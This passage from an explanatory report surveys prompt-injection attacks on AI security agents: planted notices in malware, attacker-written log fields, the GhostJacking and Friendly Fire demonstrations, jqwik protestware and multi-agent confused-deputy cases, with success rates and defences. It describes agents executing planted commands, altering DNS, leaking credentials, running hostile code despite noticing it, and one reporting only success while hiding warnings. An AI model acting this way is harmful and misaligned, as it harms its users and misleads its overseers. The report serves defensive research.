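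Another option is to delete comments before the model reads the code, as Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends. This would have removed GuardBreaker and the opening of the Hades file, but not the fake messages in Gaslight, a finished program that stored them as data.

### Success rates in the laboratory

Attackers' intent to mislead AI analysts is well documented, but no public report identifies a deployed security product that cleared or skipped a malicious file because of planted text. Laboratory tests show that this is at least possible. In one, CrowdStrike's Pangea team found that a short injection made Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, disregard a program's malicious purpose.

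Talos has the broadest collection of real samples, 84 from four malware families, dated January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques produced the outcome the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux's summary gives 35% as the rate for the techniques in general, which makes them seem more reliable than Fetterman's figures do. Even so, a technique that costs nothing and works a third of the time would be well worth using against a scanner that let the model make the final decision.

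In March 2026, Cloudflare was investigating people who misused Workers, its service for running customers' small programs, to relay internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, meant to convince any AI that the code was safe. Cloudflare's researchers then ran a larger experiment, in which they added similar notices to 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven unnamed models in 18,400 queries.

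With no notices, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Under the conditions that most favoured the attacker, detection fell to 53.3%, so the notices hid about a fifth of the scripts the models would otherwise have caught. One of the cheaper models dropped from 90% to 67%. Under other conditions, detection rose to 99% because the models treated the notices as a sign of fraud. File size affected detection more than the content of the notices did. Models caught nearly all of the small scripts but only 12% to 18% of the largest, in which a little malicious code was mixed with a lot of ordinary code.

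These numbers are a rough guide at best. Cloudflare wrote the notices and warns that a real attacker's might be subtler. The experiment also did not reproduce the processing that commercial AI services may apply to text before and after the model sees it. Under some conditions, two of the more advanced models returned garbled text or refused to answer, and Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its count of valid results. In a pipeline that treats a missing verdict as clean, each of those answers would have let a malicious script through.

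## Security logs as a channel to the defender's agent

An attacker who targets a server can be more confident of reaching the defender's language model than a malware author can, because the server logs part of what the attacker sends and the SOC's agent will read those logs. A malware author depends on an analyst giving the file to a model.

### Which parts of a log an outsider can write

When a browser requests a page, the web server adds a line to its log. The server fills in the time, the network address at the other end of the connection and the result, but the page address and browser name come from the visitor, who can put any text in both by writing their own software. Records of failed logins usually include the attempted username, even if no such user exists. Pandey and Bhujang also count the domain names a machine looks up and the data sent with a request as text that an outsider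 can supply.

Outsiders can write to error logs too. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, points out that when a user's input makes a program fail, the program usually copies the input into its error message.

A single line thus mixes things the server observed with words the visitor chose. A firewall that blocks an attack normally still records it, since the SOC wants to know who is attacking and how. Whoever reads the firewall's log therefore receives the hostile text, even though it never reached the website. In *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS, IANS faculty member Jeff Brown says that when this reader is an agent that can also change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

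Planted text may not reach the agent intact, because log systems cut long entries short, re-encode characters and rearrange fields. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, identifies which attacker-written fields survive storage in a real company's production log system, then tests whether text in each one reaches the agents and steers them. The abstract lists four possible results: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analysis that never reaches a conclusion, and tool calls chosen by the attacker. It gives no figures for them, and most published success rates come from logs that researchers wrote themselves.

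### False authority changed labels when direct orders did not

The mildest harm occurs when the agent labels a malicious entry as benign and nobody investigates it. Pandey and Bhujang tested labelling in their May 2026 experiment, along with two other tasks an analyst might hand over, summarising an entry and recommending a response. For each task they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added one of four kinds of text to the malicious ones: direct orders, false claims of authority, imitations of trusted formatting, or orders disguised as encoded data. gpt-4o-mini then processed the entries under four defence modes, which made 48 combinations of task, text and defence.

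In the naive mode, the model received the raw log and a bare description of its role. In the structured mode, it received the log with every field labelled and a notice that the contents were untrusted data. The sanitised mode also replaced phrases that looked like injections. The constrained mode kept the labelled fields but not the phrase filter, and limited the model's answer to a fixed set of labels or prewritten sentences.

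Direct orders did not get a single malicious entry labelled benign in any mode, and neither did the disguised orders. False claims of authority and imitated formatting did better, with these success rates:

| Defence mode | False authority: labels | False authority: summaries | False authority: responses | Imitated formatting: labels | Imitated formatting: summaries | Imitated formatting: responses |
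|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Sanitised | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Constrained | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

Developers have trained models to resist well-known phrases that tell them to drop their instructions, and Pandey and Bhujang think this explains the zeros. A claim of authority is harder to train against because it is sometimes true. SOC staff approve some suspicious-looking traffic, such as their own security scans, and a model that ignored every such approval would raise many false alarms. But a real administrator would not leave a note in a field that the visitor fills in, so the model can recognize a false claim by where it appears. The structured mode labelled the fields, which may be why the rate fell from 68% to 15%.

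Adding the phrase filter did not bring the rate below 15%, and constraining the answer raised it to 33%, an increase too large to be chance given a margin of error of seven to nine points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with only two possible answers defers more readily to a false administrator, but they describe the constrained mode as having three labels: benign, suspicious and malicious. Perhaps the software changed some hedged answers to "benign" to fit them into the list.

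Their overall average fell from 26.6% in the naive mode to 11.8% in the constrained mode. This average makes the defences look better than they are because it includes the two classes that rarely or never worked, which an attacker has no reason to use. An attacker who chose the best class for the task would still have corrupted 38% of summaries in the constrained mode.

### A misleading summary can redirect an investigation

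Imitated formatting corrupted nearly every summary in the naive mode but only about one label in six. A label is a single word, whereas a summary requires the model to decide what matters enough to include. According to Pandey and Bhujang, the corrupted summaries omitted the attack or played it down without labelling the entry benign, so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed them. (The one corrupted summary they print does call the entry benign, so their scoring may have been imperfect.) None of the summaries failed this way when the planted text was a disguised order, so the model was not just overlooking attacks by itself.

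A wrong label hides an entry, and a misleading summary can also lead the analyst to investigate the wrong machine. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations, each with a different unnamed model, in which the summary gave a false source address for the activity. In one of them, a failed login seemed to come from a payroll computer, and the model advised the analyst to check the false address for signs of compromise. These were single examples, so they don't measure how often the trick works.

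Attackers can also cause an agent to raise false alarms. For *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima tested an agent that used Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from computers after a break-in. Planted text led the agent to report a legitimate browser-update task as malicious and to make up reasons. The attacker in this test already controlled one of the computers under investigation, and so had more access than an outsider sending web requests.

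An analyst could catch either mistake by reading the original records, but the SOC installed the agent so that analysts would not have to read them all. An invented reason also makes checking seem less necessary.

### What a test of one small model can show

Pandey and Bhujang call their results for gpt-4o-mini a snapshot, and one of their side experiments shows how quickly such results go out of date. They wrote a simple program to stand in for the model, with success rates based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of detections in the naive mode, but with the real model they suppressed none. The 68% figure for false authority could be just as far off for a current model.

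The attack's success also depends on the analyst's request. Nakajima ran one evidence-hiding attack on four models, with four versions of the request and 50 trials of each combination. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B hid the evidence in every trial when the analyst asked for a concise evaluation, but in none when the request specified the steps and an exact output format. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hid it in 0% to 34% of trials, depending on the request. Nakajima credits both the strict format and the fixed objectives for the protection, but the test can't separate their effects. Pandey and Bhujang's constrained mode, which fixed only the form of the answer, was a much less effective defense.

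Text that fits the agent's job works better than text telling it to abandon the job, and this pattern is more likely to hold for other models. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, found it in agents that diagnose faults in online services and propose repairs. They planted false explanations of an error, each with a harmful repair, such as reverting a program to an old, insecure version. Over 180 trials, agents running GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 adopted the harmful repair about 90% of the time. The researchers then attached the same kind of repair to ten standard injection texts and tried them on the set-up that was easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent recognised more than half of the attempts as malicious.

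LevelBlue's planted texts were also orders, but all three models followed them. The zero results in the other two studies show only that models resist familiar orders. They may still follow other instructions in a log.

False explanations are also hard for a person to catch. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that the agents often added true details they had looked up themselves, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer asked to approve the repair would see a diagnosis that matched the company's systems.

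The researchers stopped all of these attacks by replacing user-written text with neutral placeholders before the agent read the logs. The agents did their ordinary work about as well without the original text, because finding a fault seldom depends on what a visitor typed. However, a security agent often needs that text to find an intruder. A SOC that used placeholders would keep the original text for its human analysts, but its agent could no longer examine the request that carried the attack.

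### Agents that run commands from the log

A wrong diagnosis does more damage if the agent can act on it. In April 2026, Shah tested agents that read cloud logs and try to fix the problems they find. The benchmark put 32 hostile texts and ten harmless controls into real Amazon cloud logs and similar records. Eight models could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran.

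Each model received each hostile text five times. When the models were told in the prompt that they could investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These rates differ so much that a SOC could hardly predict its own risk from a test of any one of these models.

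Sonnet never issued an exact copy of the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it issued a different dangerous command that it had devised itself. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably did influence it. Opus's results are harder to interpret because it issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with hostile texts and 18% of trials with harmless ones. An agent that issues dangerous commands in response to harmless records is a risk even without an attack.

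Shah argues that recognising an attack is a different skill from resisting it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro called one text suspicious, but removed only the most obviously malicious part of the command and issued the rest. The totals Shah cites for Sonnet are weaker evidence, because the 115 trials (of 160) in which it flagged an injection and the 31 in which it issued a dangerous command might not overlap.

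The models issued the planted command much less often when Shah told them to report their findings without carrying out any fixes. Four of the eight never issued it, three did so in fewer than 2% of trials, and Llama still did so in 30%.

Filters helped very little. Google's filter detected none of the 32 texts, while Microsoft's filter and an open-source classifier each detected one. Amazon's filter did not inspect material returned by tools, so it could not detect any. Yet the filters recognised the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Shah thinks the filters have learned to spot blunt commands, and that a realistic log makes a planted command look like routine maintenance. Checking the commands the agent tried to issue worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands are recognisable regardless of what led the agent to them. Shah gives no detection rate for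 this check.

### GhostJacking: a blocked request that took over a domain

At DEF CON 34, Tenet, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, showed that a request can manipulate an agent even after a firewall has blocked it. Tenet calls the technique GhostJacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the main demonstration, in which a firewall run by Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for its customers, blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word. An analyst later asked an agent to review the blocked events. The agent treated the planted text as a problem to fix, changed DNS settings, which tell other computers where to find a company's website and mail server, and reported the issue as resolved. The change would have sent visitors and email to the attacker.

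The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never copied a planted command in Shah's test. The two results are compatible because Shah used fixed texts and counted only exact copies, whereas Tenet's attack only had to produce the intended outcome. Tenet also used one AI session to develop an adaptive attack on another, revising it after each refusal. It is unclear whether this process produced the text used in the Cloudflare demonstration. Sonnet 4.6 also refused hackerbot-claw's much cruder orders at ambient-code.

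The attack worked only if the agent could both read firewall events and change DNS settings. According to SC Media, Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable set-up, including six Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by saying that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but it seems to be counting customers as vulnerable, since the same article says that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog.

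Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog and to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. These attacks did not involve a firewall. Websites often expose the keys they use to send error reports, and anyone who has a key can send false reports. Claude Code read a false Datadog alert, ran the attacker's program and gave away cloud credentials. Sentry's own agent repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then trusted it.

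Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June 2026 and calls the underlying pattern "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end". A log service can't remove hostile text without also removing evidence, so the customer has to limit what the agent may do after reading it. Tenet recommends blocking the agent's outbound network access by default and having a person approve its commands. In the Datadog case, blocking network access would have stopped the agent from downloading the attacker's program. The block presumably would not stop the DNS change, because an agent that manages a Cloudflare account needs a connection to Cloudflare.

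### Automatic responses aimed at the wrong target

In each GhostJacking demonstration, somebody first asked the agent to look at the log. But some SOCs let a model block addresses or isolate computers from the network in response to alerts, without anyone asking it to. Nguyen calls it "actuator hijacking" when planted log text makes such a system take a harmful action.

Tricking the agent into a disruptive action, such as cutting off a server, is the most serious of the harms, partly because the attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep sending requests until it happens. An intruder trying to stay hidden needs the agent to mislabel every entry that would reveal the intrusion. At a success rate of 68% per entry, an intrusion that left five such entries would escape notice only about 15% of the time, if the labels were independent. Disruptive actions are also harder for a SOC to undo.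 An analyst can correct a label or a summary by going back to the original log, usually losing only time. If the agent isolates the server that handles everyone's logins, the company has an outage before any analyst has read anything.

Nguyen tested this on a working detection and response system in which a model read logs and sent rules to firewalls. The attacker had no access to the security operations center (SOC) and could only cause activity on a monitored machine. The undefended system took a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, and in one of these it caused an outage by blocking the gateway that connects the network to other networks.

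Nguyen then added a rule that every detail of a privileged action, such as the address to block, had to come from a trusted field of the parsed log, not from the model's free text. None of the eight attack scenarios succeeded after that. With only eight tests, however, a defence that failed one time in five would still pass them all about a sixth of the time. Nguyen also used only one model and one deployment.

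A detail from a trusted field can still point to the wrong machine, for example if the attacker has forged the source of some traffic. Agent-Lock, the system Addington presents in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, therefore includes a list of critical machines that the agent may never isolate or shut down, regardless of what the logs show. It also checks whether the evidence for an action came from a source that outsiders can write to. Addington tested it on 50 synthetic incidents, including ten with planted instructions and five with forged logs that implicated the company's own machines. On those 15, an unprotected GPT-4 agent took a destructive or incorrect action 22% of the time. With Agent-Lock it never did, but its rate of correct responses to real threats fell from 98% to 94%.

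Another of Addington's results is hard to reconcile with the 22%. When only the check on the source of evidence was switched off, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded, a far higher rate than against the agent with no protection at all. The paper does not explain the difference. The unprotected agent also took a wrong action in 14% of cases that involved unusual but harmless activity, where no attacker had written anything.

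## Friendly Fire: a security review that ran the attacker's program

Reviewing code can be riskier for a defender agent than reading logs, because it often involves running some of the code. If an attacker wrote the library under review, the agent has to work out which of the attacker's programs are safe to run.

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group often critical of AI companies, demonstrated an attack they named Friendly Fire. They asked two popular coding agents to check a library for security problems, and the agents ran a hostile program that came with it.

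### A standard installation and a one-line task

The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Both ran on Linux without plug-ins or special configuration.

The permission mode was the important setting. A coding agent can ask its user before every command or run everything without asking. Milanov and Khlaaf chose a mode in between, which Anthropic calls auto mode and OpenAI calls auto-review. In these modes, an AI model makes most approval decisions, and the user hears only about commands the model considers risky. The Hacker News pointed out that users had to turn these modes on themselves at the time.

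The library was geopy, which Python programs use to look up map coordinates. The researchers added the hostile program and a few ordinary-looking files to their own copy. They asked the agents only to "Perform security testing on" the folder that held this copy. The agents read the files, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking anyone. A real attacker could then have run any code on the reviewer's machine, which is known as remote code execution. The demonstration stopped there, and The Hacker News knew of no real attack that had used the method.

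Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. It may have worked nearly every time or one time in ten, and the newer models may have resisted more often than the older one. Even a one-in-ten rate would be enough for an attacker who had poisoned a popular library. At that rate, if agents at 20 companies independently reviewed the same update, the chance that at least one would run the program is about 88%.

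The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. That is fairly good evidence that the weakness is not specific to one model or one company's training.

### Running the program looked like part of the job

Ordinary-looking documentation made running the program seem a normal step in checking the project, so an agent that trusted the documentation would run the program to do the review properly. Nothing in the library gave the agents an obvious order. Friendly Fire therefore depends more on false evidence than on commands, although the documentation did recommend the step the attacker wanted.

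The trick also counts as persuasion under the rough test of whether the text might fool a competent person. Developers routinely run scripts that come with other people's projects, often after reading only the instructions. A malware analyst would probably be more careful and use an isolated machine.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection attempts in the library, both said no. That answer was defensible in a narrow sense, because the files contained nothing like the blunt orders people usually associate with prompt injection. But the agents had also inspected the program itself and wrongly decided it was safe.

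Two of the newer models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, ran the program even in some runs where they noticed that something was wrong. Sonnet 5 recognised that it was not part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that it was not what it appeared to be. This failure is strange in a security review, where the user would want to hear about an unexplained program. Shah found a similar gap between recognising an attack and resisting it when agents read cloud logs.

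Sonnet 4.6 had refused hackerbot-claw's orders at ambient-code, which plainly conflicted with the model's task as a reviewer. Friendly Fire involved no such conflict, and neither did the false explanations that misled the repair agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested.

### An open order from a library's own maintainer

A useful comparison is jqwik, a library for testing Java programs whose maintainer, Johannes Link, objects to generative AI on ethical grounds. On 25 May 2026, he released a version that, during every test run, printed instructions for AI coding agents to delete their users' jqwik tests and code. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that the software hid the message from people watching a terminal but left it in the raw output that an agent reads.

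A user found the message two days later. *Protestware for coding agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Link called it "openly communicated resistance". The source code was public and the function was named for its purpose, but according to Snyk's timeline, the release notes did not disclose the message until after people had complained. Link later replaced the order with a milder one that tells agents not to use jqwik and to ignore its results.

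In the one documented encounter, Claude Code flagged the order on the first test run, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. The AI Now Institute says other agents did not stop it, but names none and cites no evidence. Snyk answers "Mostly no" to the question of whether the trick worked. It describes no case in which an agent deleted anything, but warns that a weaker agent might have.

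Claude Code caught the destructive order in the jqwik message but missed the misleading documentation in Friendly Fire. The comparison is loose, because the agents were doing different jobs and only Friendly Fire was a controlled demonstration. Still, the jqwik message was unrelated to the user's request and used a phrase that developers have trained models to resist.

Nesbitt thinks jqwik may be the first protest of this kind aimed at a program instead of a person. Conventional scanners had nothing to flag, since the library only printed a sentence and the release came from its legitimate maintainer. The sentence was harmless to anyone who wasn't using an AI agent.

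### Defensive agents as a new route of attack

The same was true of the hostile program in Friendly Fire. Nothing in geopy's own code called it, so a developer would have been safe using the library without a review, but would have let the attacker in by asking an agent to check the library first.

Milanov and Khlaaf argue more broadly that an agent reviewing code at scale has to read files from strangers and run commands without waiting for a person. They believe no model update will stop models from confusing evidence with instructions. They conclude that anyone who can get text into the code under review has a chance of controlling the reviewer's machine, using only the access the agent needs for its job.

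An attacker who controls a library already has other ways to do damage, as the Hades packages showed. The agent also lets the attacker reach people who are only inspecting the code and have not yet decided to trust it, including security teams that examine hostile software on purpose and companies that have an agent check each update automatically. Milanov and Khlaaf point out that nobody might be watching an automatic process.

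"Friendly Fire" concludes that organisations with safety-critical operations should not let any AI agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. The same applies if the agent's output goes unsanitised into an automated process or informs decisions about security or safety. That last condition would rule out almost every defender agent, including one that only labels alerts for an analyst. The accompanying policy brief from the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agentic AI for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure at all. The researchers were responding partly to a US executive order of June 2026 that promoted AI for defence.

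Friendly Fire supports the advice about running code much better than it supports the general ban. One successful attack shows that a risk exists, but not that it outweighs the benefit of what the agents catch, such as the malicious pull requests Datadog's BewAIre identified. Milanov and Khlaaf give that benefit little weight because they consider claims about AI's value to attackers unproven. That premise was debatable in July and looks weaker since the NCSC's November report. However, defenders can fix many of the weaknesses behind those attacks without an agent.

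### Containment protects the machine but not the verdict

The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about Friendly Fire, although the attack fell outside the companies' formal policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company had replied to questions about it when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared, and most of the responses came from other people.

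Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI accepts the technical claim but not the conclusion about defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common design in which one process takes in untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to guard it. This seems right about Friendly Fire and is close to the researchers' own advice, most of which applies only when an agent combines such powers. A team that separates them can heed the researchers' argument and still use AI for defence.

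A sandbox is the most familiar way to do this. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, defends Codex, saying that its standard sandbox stops a program from writing outside the project folder and that network access is off by default. With these defaults, a hostile program could run, but it could not send out stolen data or download anything more. Vaughan bases this on Codex's design and doesn't report rerunning the attack.

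It is unclear whether this sandbox was in place during the demonstration. The Hacker News says that the program ran directly on the host machine with no sandbox, although Vaughan describes the sandbox as standard. Both could be right, because auto-review also decides whether a command may have wider access than the sandbox allows. If the reviewing model let the hostile program out, the sandbox's protection depended on that model's judgement. A sandbox that no model can open would protect the host better.

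Milanov and Khlaaf object that sandboxes have flaws too, and cite two found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026, but they did not try to escape from one. An attacker who had to escape would need a second flaw, of a kind that vendors can patch, which makes the attack harder and probably rarer. A sandbox may not be enough for a hospital or a power station, but for most companies it is a large improvement on running a stranger's program next to their passwords.

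The agent in Friendly Fire mistakenly ran the program and judged it safe. A sandbox limits the damage from running the program but doesn't correct the judgment. If the company then trusts the agent's report and installs the library on its ordinary machines, the sandbox no longer protects it. Of the researchers' objections, sandboxing therefore does the least to address the one about using an agent's output for security decisions.

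A fixed rule can prevent the first mistake altogether. Vaughan suggests having ordinary software refuse any command that would run a script from the project under review. The project's documentation cannot override such a rule, but the rule would have to cover every kind of program, since the agents sometimes launched the hostile program directly. It would also stop the agent from running the project's real tests, so the agent would find fewer problems.

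### The human reviewer is no safer

Milanov and Khlaaf expect that requiring a person to approve each command would fail, because people who approve many requests stop reading them and many developers would not recognise the danger anyway. Vaughan recommends manual approval but concedes that a developer in the middle of a long audit might approve the program without scrutiny.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best data on how often people refuse dangerous permission requests. The company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and at one point replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless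 than usual, but real users also approve 97% of the requests they see.

Anthropic and the AI Now Institute agree that human approval is weak. Anthropic treats this as a reason to let a model do the approving, while the institute treats it as a reason not to deploy the agent. The experiment does not settle which of them is right about Friendly Fire, because it used clearly dangerous commands. The command in Friendly Fire looked routine and had already passed the automated check, so a person would also have had little reason to reject it.

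People may do better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Asking once whether the agent may run anything from an untrusted library might therefore work better than asking about each command, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Since July the risky mode has become the default

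Friendly Fire did not depend on a flaw in a particular version, so there was never a patch to wait for. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode in other ways, such as giving the classifier more context and checking files for attempts to hijack the model. The file check may not help much against Friendly Fire, because it looks for hostile instructions, and two models had already looked for those and found none. OpenAI also updated auto-review around the start of August.

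The closest either company has come to replying is a remark by Anthropic's Cat Wu, quoted by Willison (2026), that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", which referred to prompt injection in general. Anthropic's August announcement does not mention Friendly Fire. No retest on the later versions appears to be public, so it is unknown whether the original attack still works.

The wider problem may remain. In late August the researcher Johann Rehberger reported beating auto mode with Claude Opus 5 about 80% of the time. Willison says a misleading environment, rather than an injected order, led the agent to run hostile code. In a few runs Claude noticed and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

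Far more people now use auto mode, which Friendly Fire needed. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August, and its *Permission modes* page now lists it as the standard starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. The same page warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and treats the sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach, as a separate layer. A developer who asks Claude Code to check a stranger's library today will usually be in auto mode without having chosen it, and still has to make sure Claude Code is running in a sandbox.

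## Agents that deceive other agents through messages

Hackerbot-claw, the malware authors and the Friendly Fire researchers all left text in files, emails or bug reports for an agent to find. Agents also receive messages from other agents. The sender may be an allied agent that an attacker has already fooled, or a hostile agent that can read the reply and change its approach.

### Why agents believe their colleagues

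Many AI systems divide work among several agents. An orchestrator splits a request into tasks, gives each task to a subagent with suitable tools, and reads the subagent's report before choosing the next step. Hubbard describes phishing triage in which different agents check an email's wording, links and attachments, and an orchestrator could coordinate them in this way.

The orchestrator usually sees only the subagent's report. To check the report, it would have to open the attachment itself, which would defeat the purpose of having a subagent. The harness may label the report with the subagent's name, but that label can be correct even when the subagent is repeating something an attacker wrote.

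*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that subagents also typically carry out an orchestrator's orders without independent checks. In an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to, even though the request was not disguised.

In security engineering, a "confused deputy" is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. For example, a clerk with access to personnel files becomes a confused deputy by reading out a salary to a caller who falsely claims to be from head office. The clerk is allowed to open the file, so checking the clerk's permissions would reveal nothing wrong.

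### A web page that became a colleague's report

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, turned whole teams of agents into confused deputies. They tested three open-source systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, running on two OpenAI models and two Google models. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to open, and tried to make the system run a program that would give the attacker control of the user's computer.

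The subagent that opened the page found text resembling a report of a technical problem and passed it to the orchestrator. To the orchestrator, this looked like the subagent's honest account of an error and a way round it, so it asked the subagent that runs code to try the solution. That subagent then ran the attacker's program. Because orchestrators are supposed to work round errors, the attack didn't require any agent to abandon its task.

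These are the success rates when a web page delivered the attack, with about 60 trials for each combination:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task record | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without one | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
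| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups, but these don't quite match their detailed results. For example, they give an average of 58% for AutoGen's fixed order, although no model scored below 60% in that set-up.

Standard injection texts succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on the same systems, wherever they were tested. GPT-4o also never ran such a program when a user openly asked for it. A SOC that tested only GPT-4o by itself, with familiar attacks, would have concluded that it was safe. Giving the agents separate powers didn't help much, because one subagent read the hostile page and reported on it, and another agent ran code after reading the report.

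Some teams ran the program even though one member had recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that reads files wrote its own version with a note not to execute it, but a third agent then did. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the hostile code but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it. A defender agent's suspicion similarly has no effect if the agent that makes the decision never receives it.

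### Newer orchestrators still follow bad advice

The models in that experiment date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. No known study has repeated it on 2026 models. The closest successor is the TrustFork benchmark, which Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) present in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. They tested eight models as orchestrators, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, in up to three harnesses each. Each orchestrator had four subagents. Three worked for the user, and the fourth had a risky goal, such as going along with a hostile instruction.

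When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still followed it 72% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6-Sol did so 49% of the time in one harness and 55% in another, while Kimi-K3 did so 92% of the time.

These percentages make the problem look more common than it was. In the benchmark's tally, the risky subagent kept its influence after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs. Kimi-K3 had the lowest score for harmful outcomes, so its 92% probably rests on few cases. The rates are not comparable with those of Triedman and colleagues, because in this benchmark one subagent was working towards a risky goal from the start.

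The label on each subagent could show its model family, and the researchers sometimes swapped the labels without changing the models. Swapping them made orchestrators obtain the risky response nearly three times as often. In one run, a subagent was falsely labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator let it run a hostile clean-up program and had the program checked only after it had deleted the files. An attacker who could forge such a label would gain influence without writing anything persuasive.

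Mao and colleagues also tried three defences. Hiding the labels helped most consistently. Checking before acting helped only if the harness gave the orchestrator enough evidence to check, and even orchestrators with plenty of evidence often ignored it. When orchestrators had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

### ServiceNow agents that recruited stronger colleagues

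Companies use ServiceNow to handle tickets that staff submit about requests and problems with their computer systems. Its AI agents, sold under the name Now Assist, can find one another and share work without anyone planning it. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni used this feature to read a ticket that his test account wasn't authorized to see.

Costello used an account that could file tickets but not read other people's. He filed a ticket containing planted instructions, then had an administrator ask an agent to process it. The agent, whose job was to read and categorise tickets, could not carry out the instructions alone, so it recruited a more powerful agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the one Costello had filed. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt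 injection was on during all of these tests.

The agents were confused deputies because they ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the conversation. The instructions came from Costello's account, but the software never applied that account's limits to them. A SOC agent that reads employees' reports of suspicious emails could have the same weakness if it runs with an analyst's privileges.

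ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello as saying the finding is alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". By default, agents deployed in the same place joined the same team and could discover one another, which many administrators probably didn't know.

AppOmni gives no success rate, and it sells a tool for monitoring such agents. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the work as risk research, not as an incident. Costello's main advice, which doesn't require buying anything, is to have a person approve any action that changes records or sends email, and to put agents in small, separate teams so that a harmless agent cannot recruit a powerful one.

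### A hostile partner that kept asking questions

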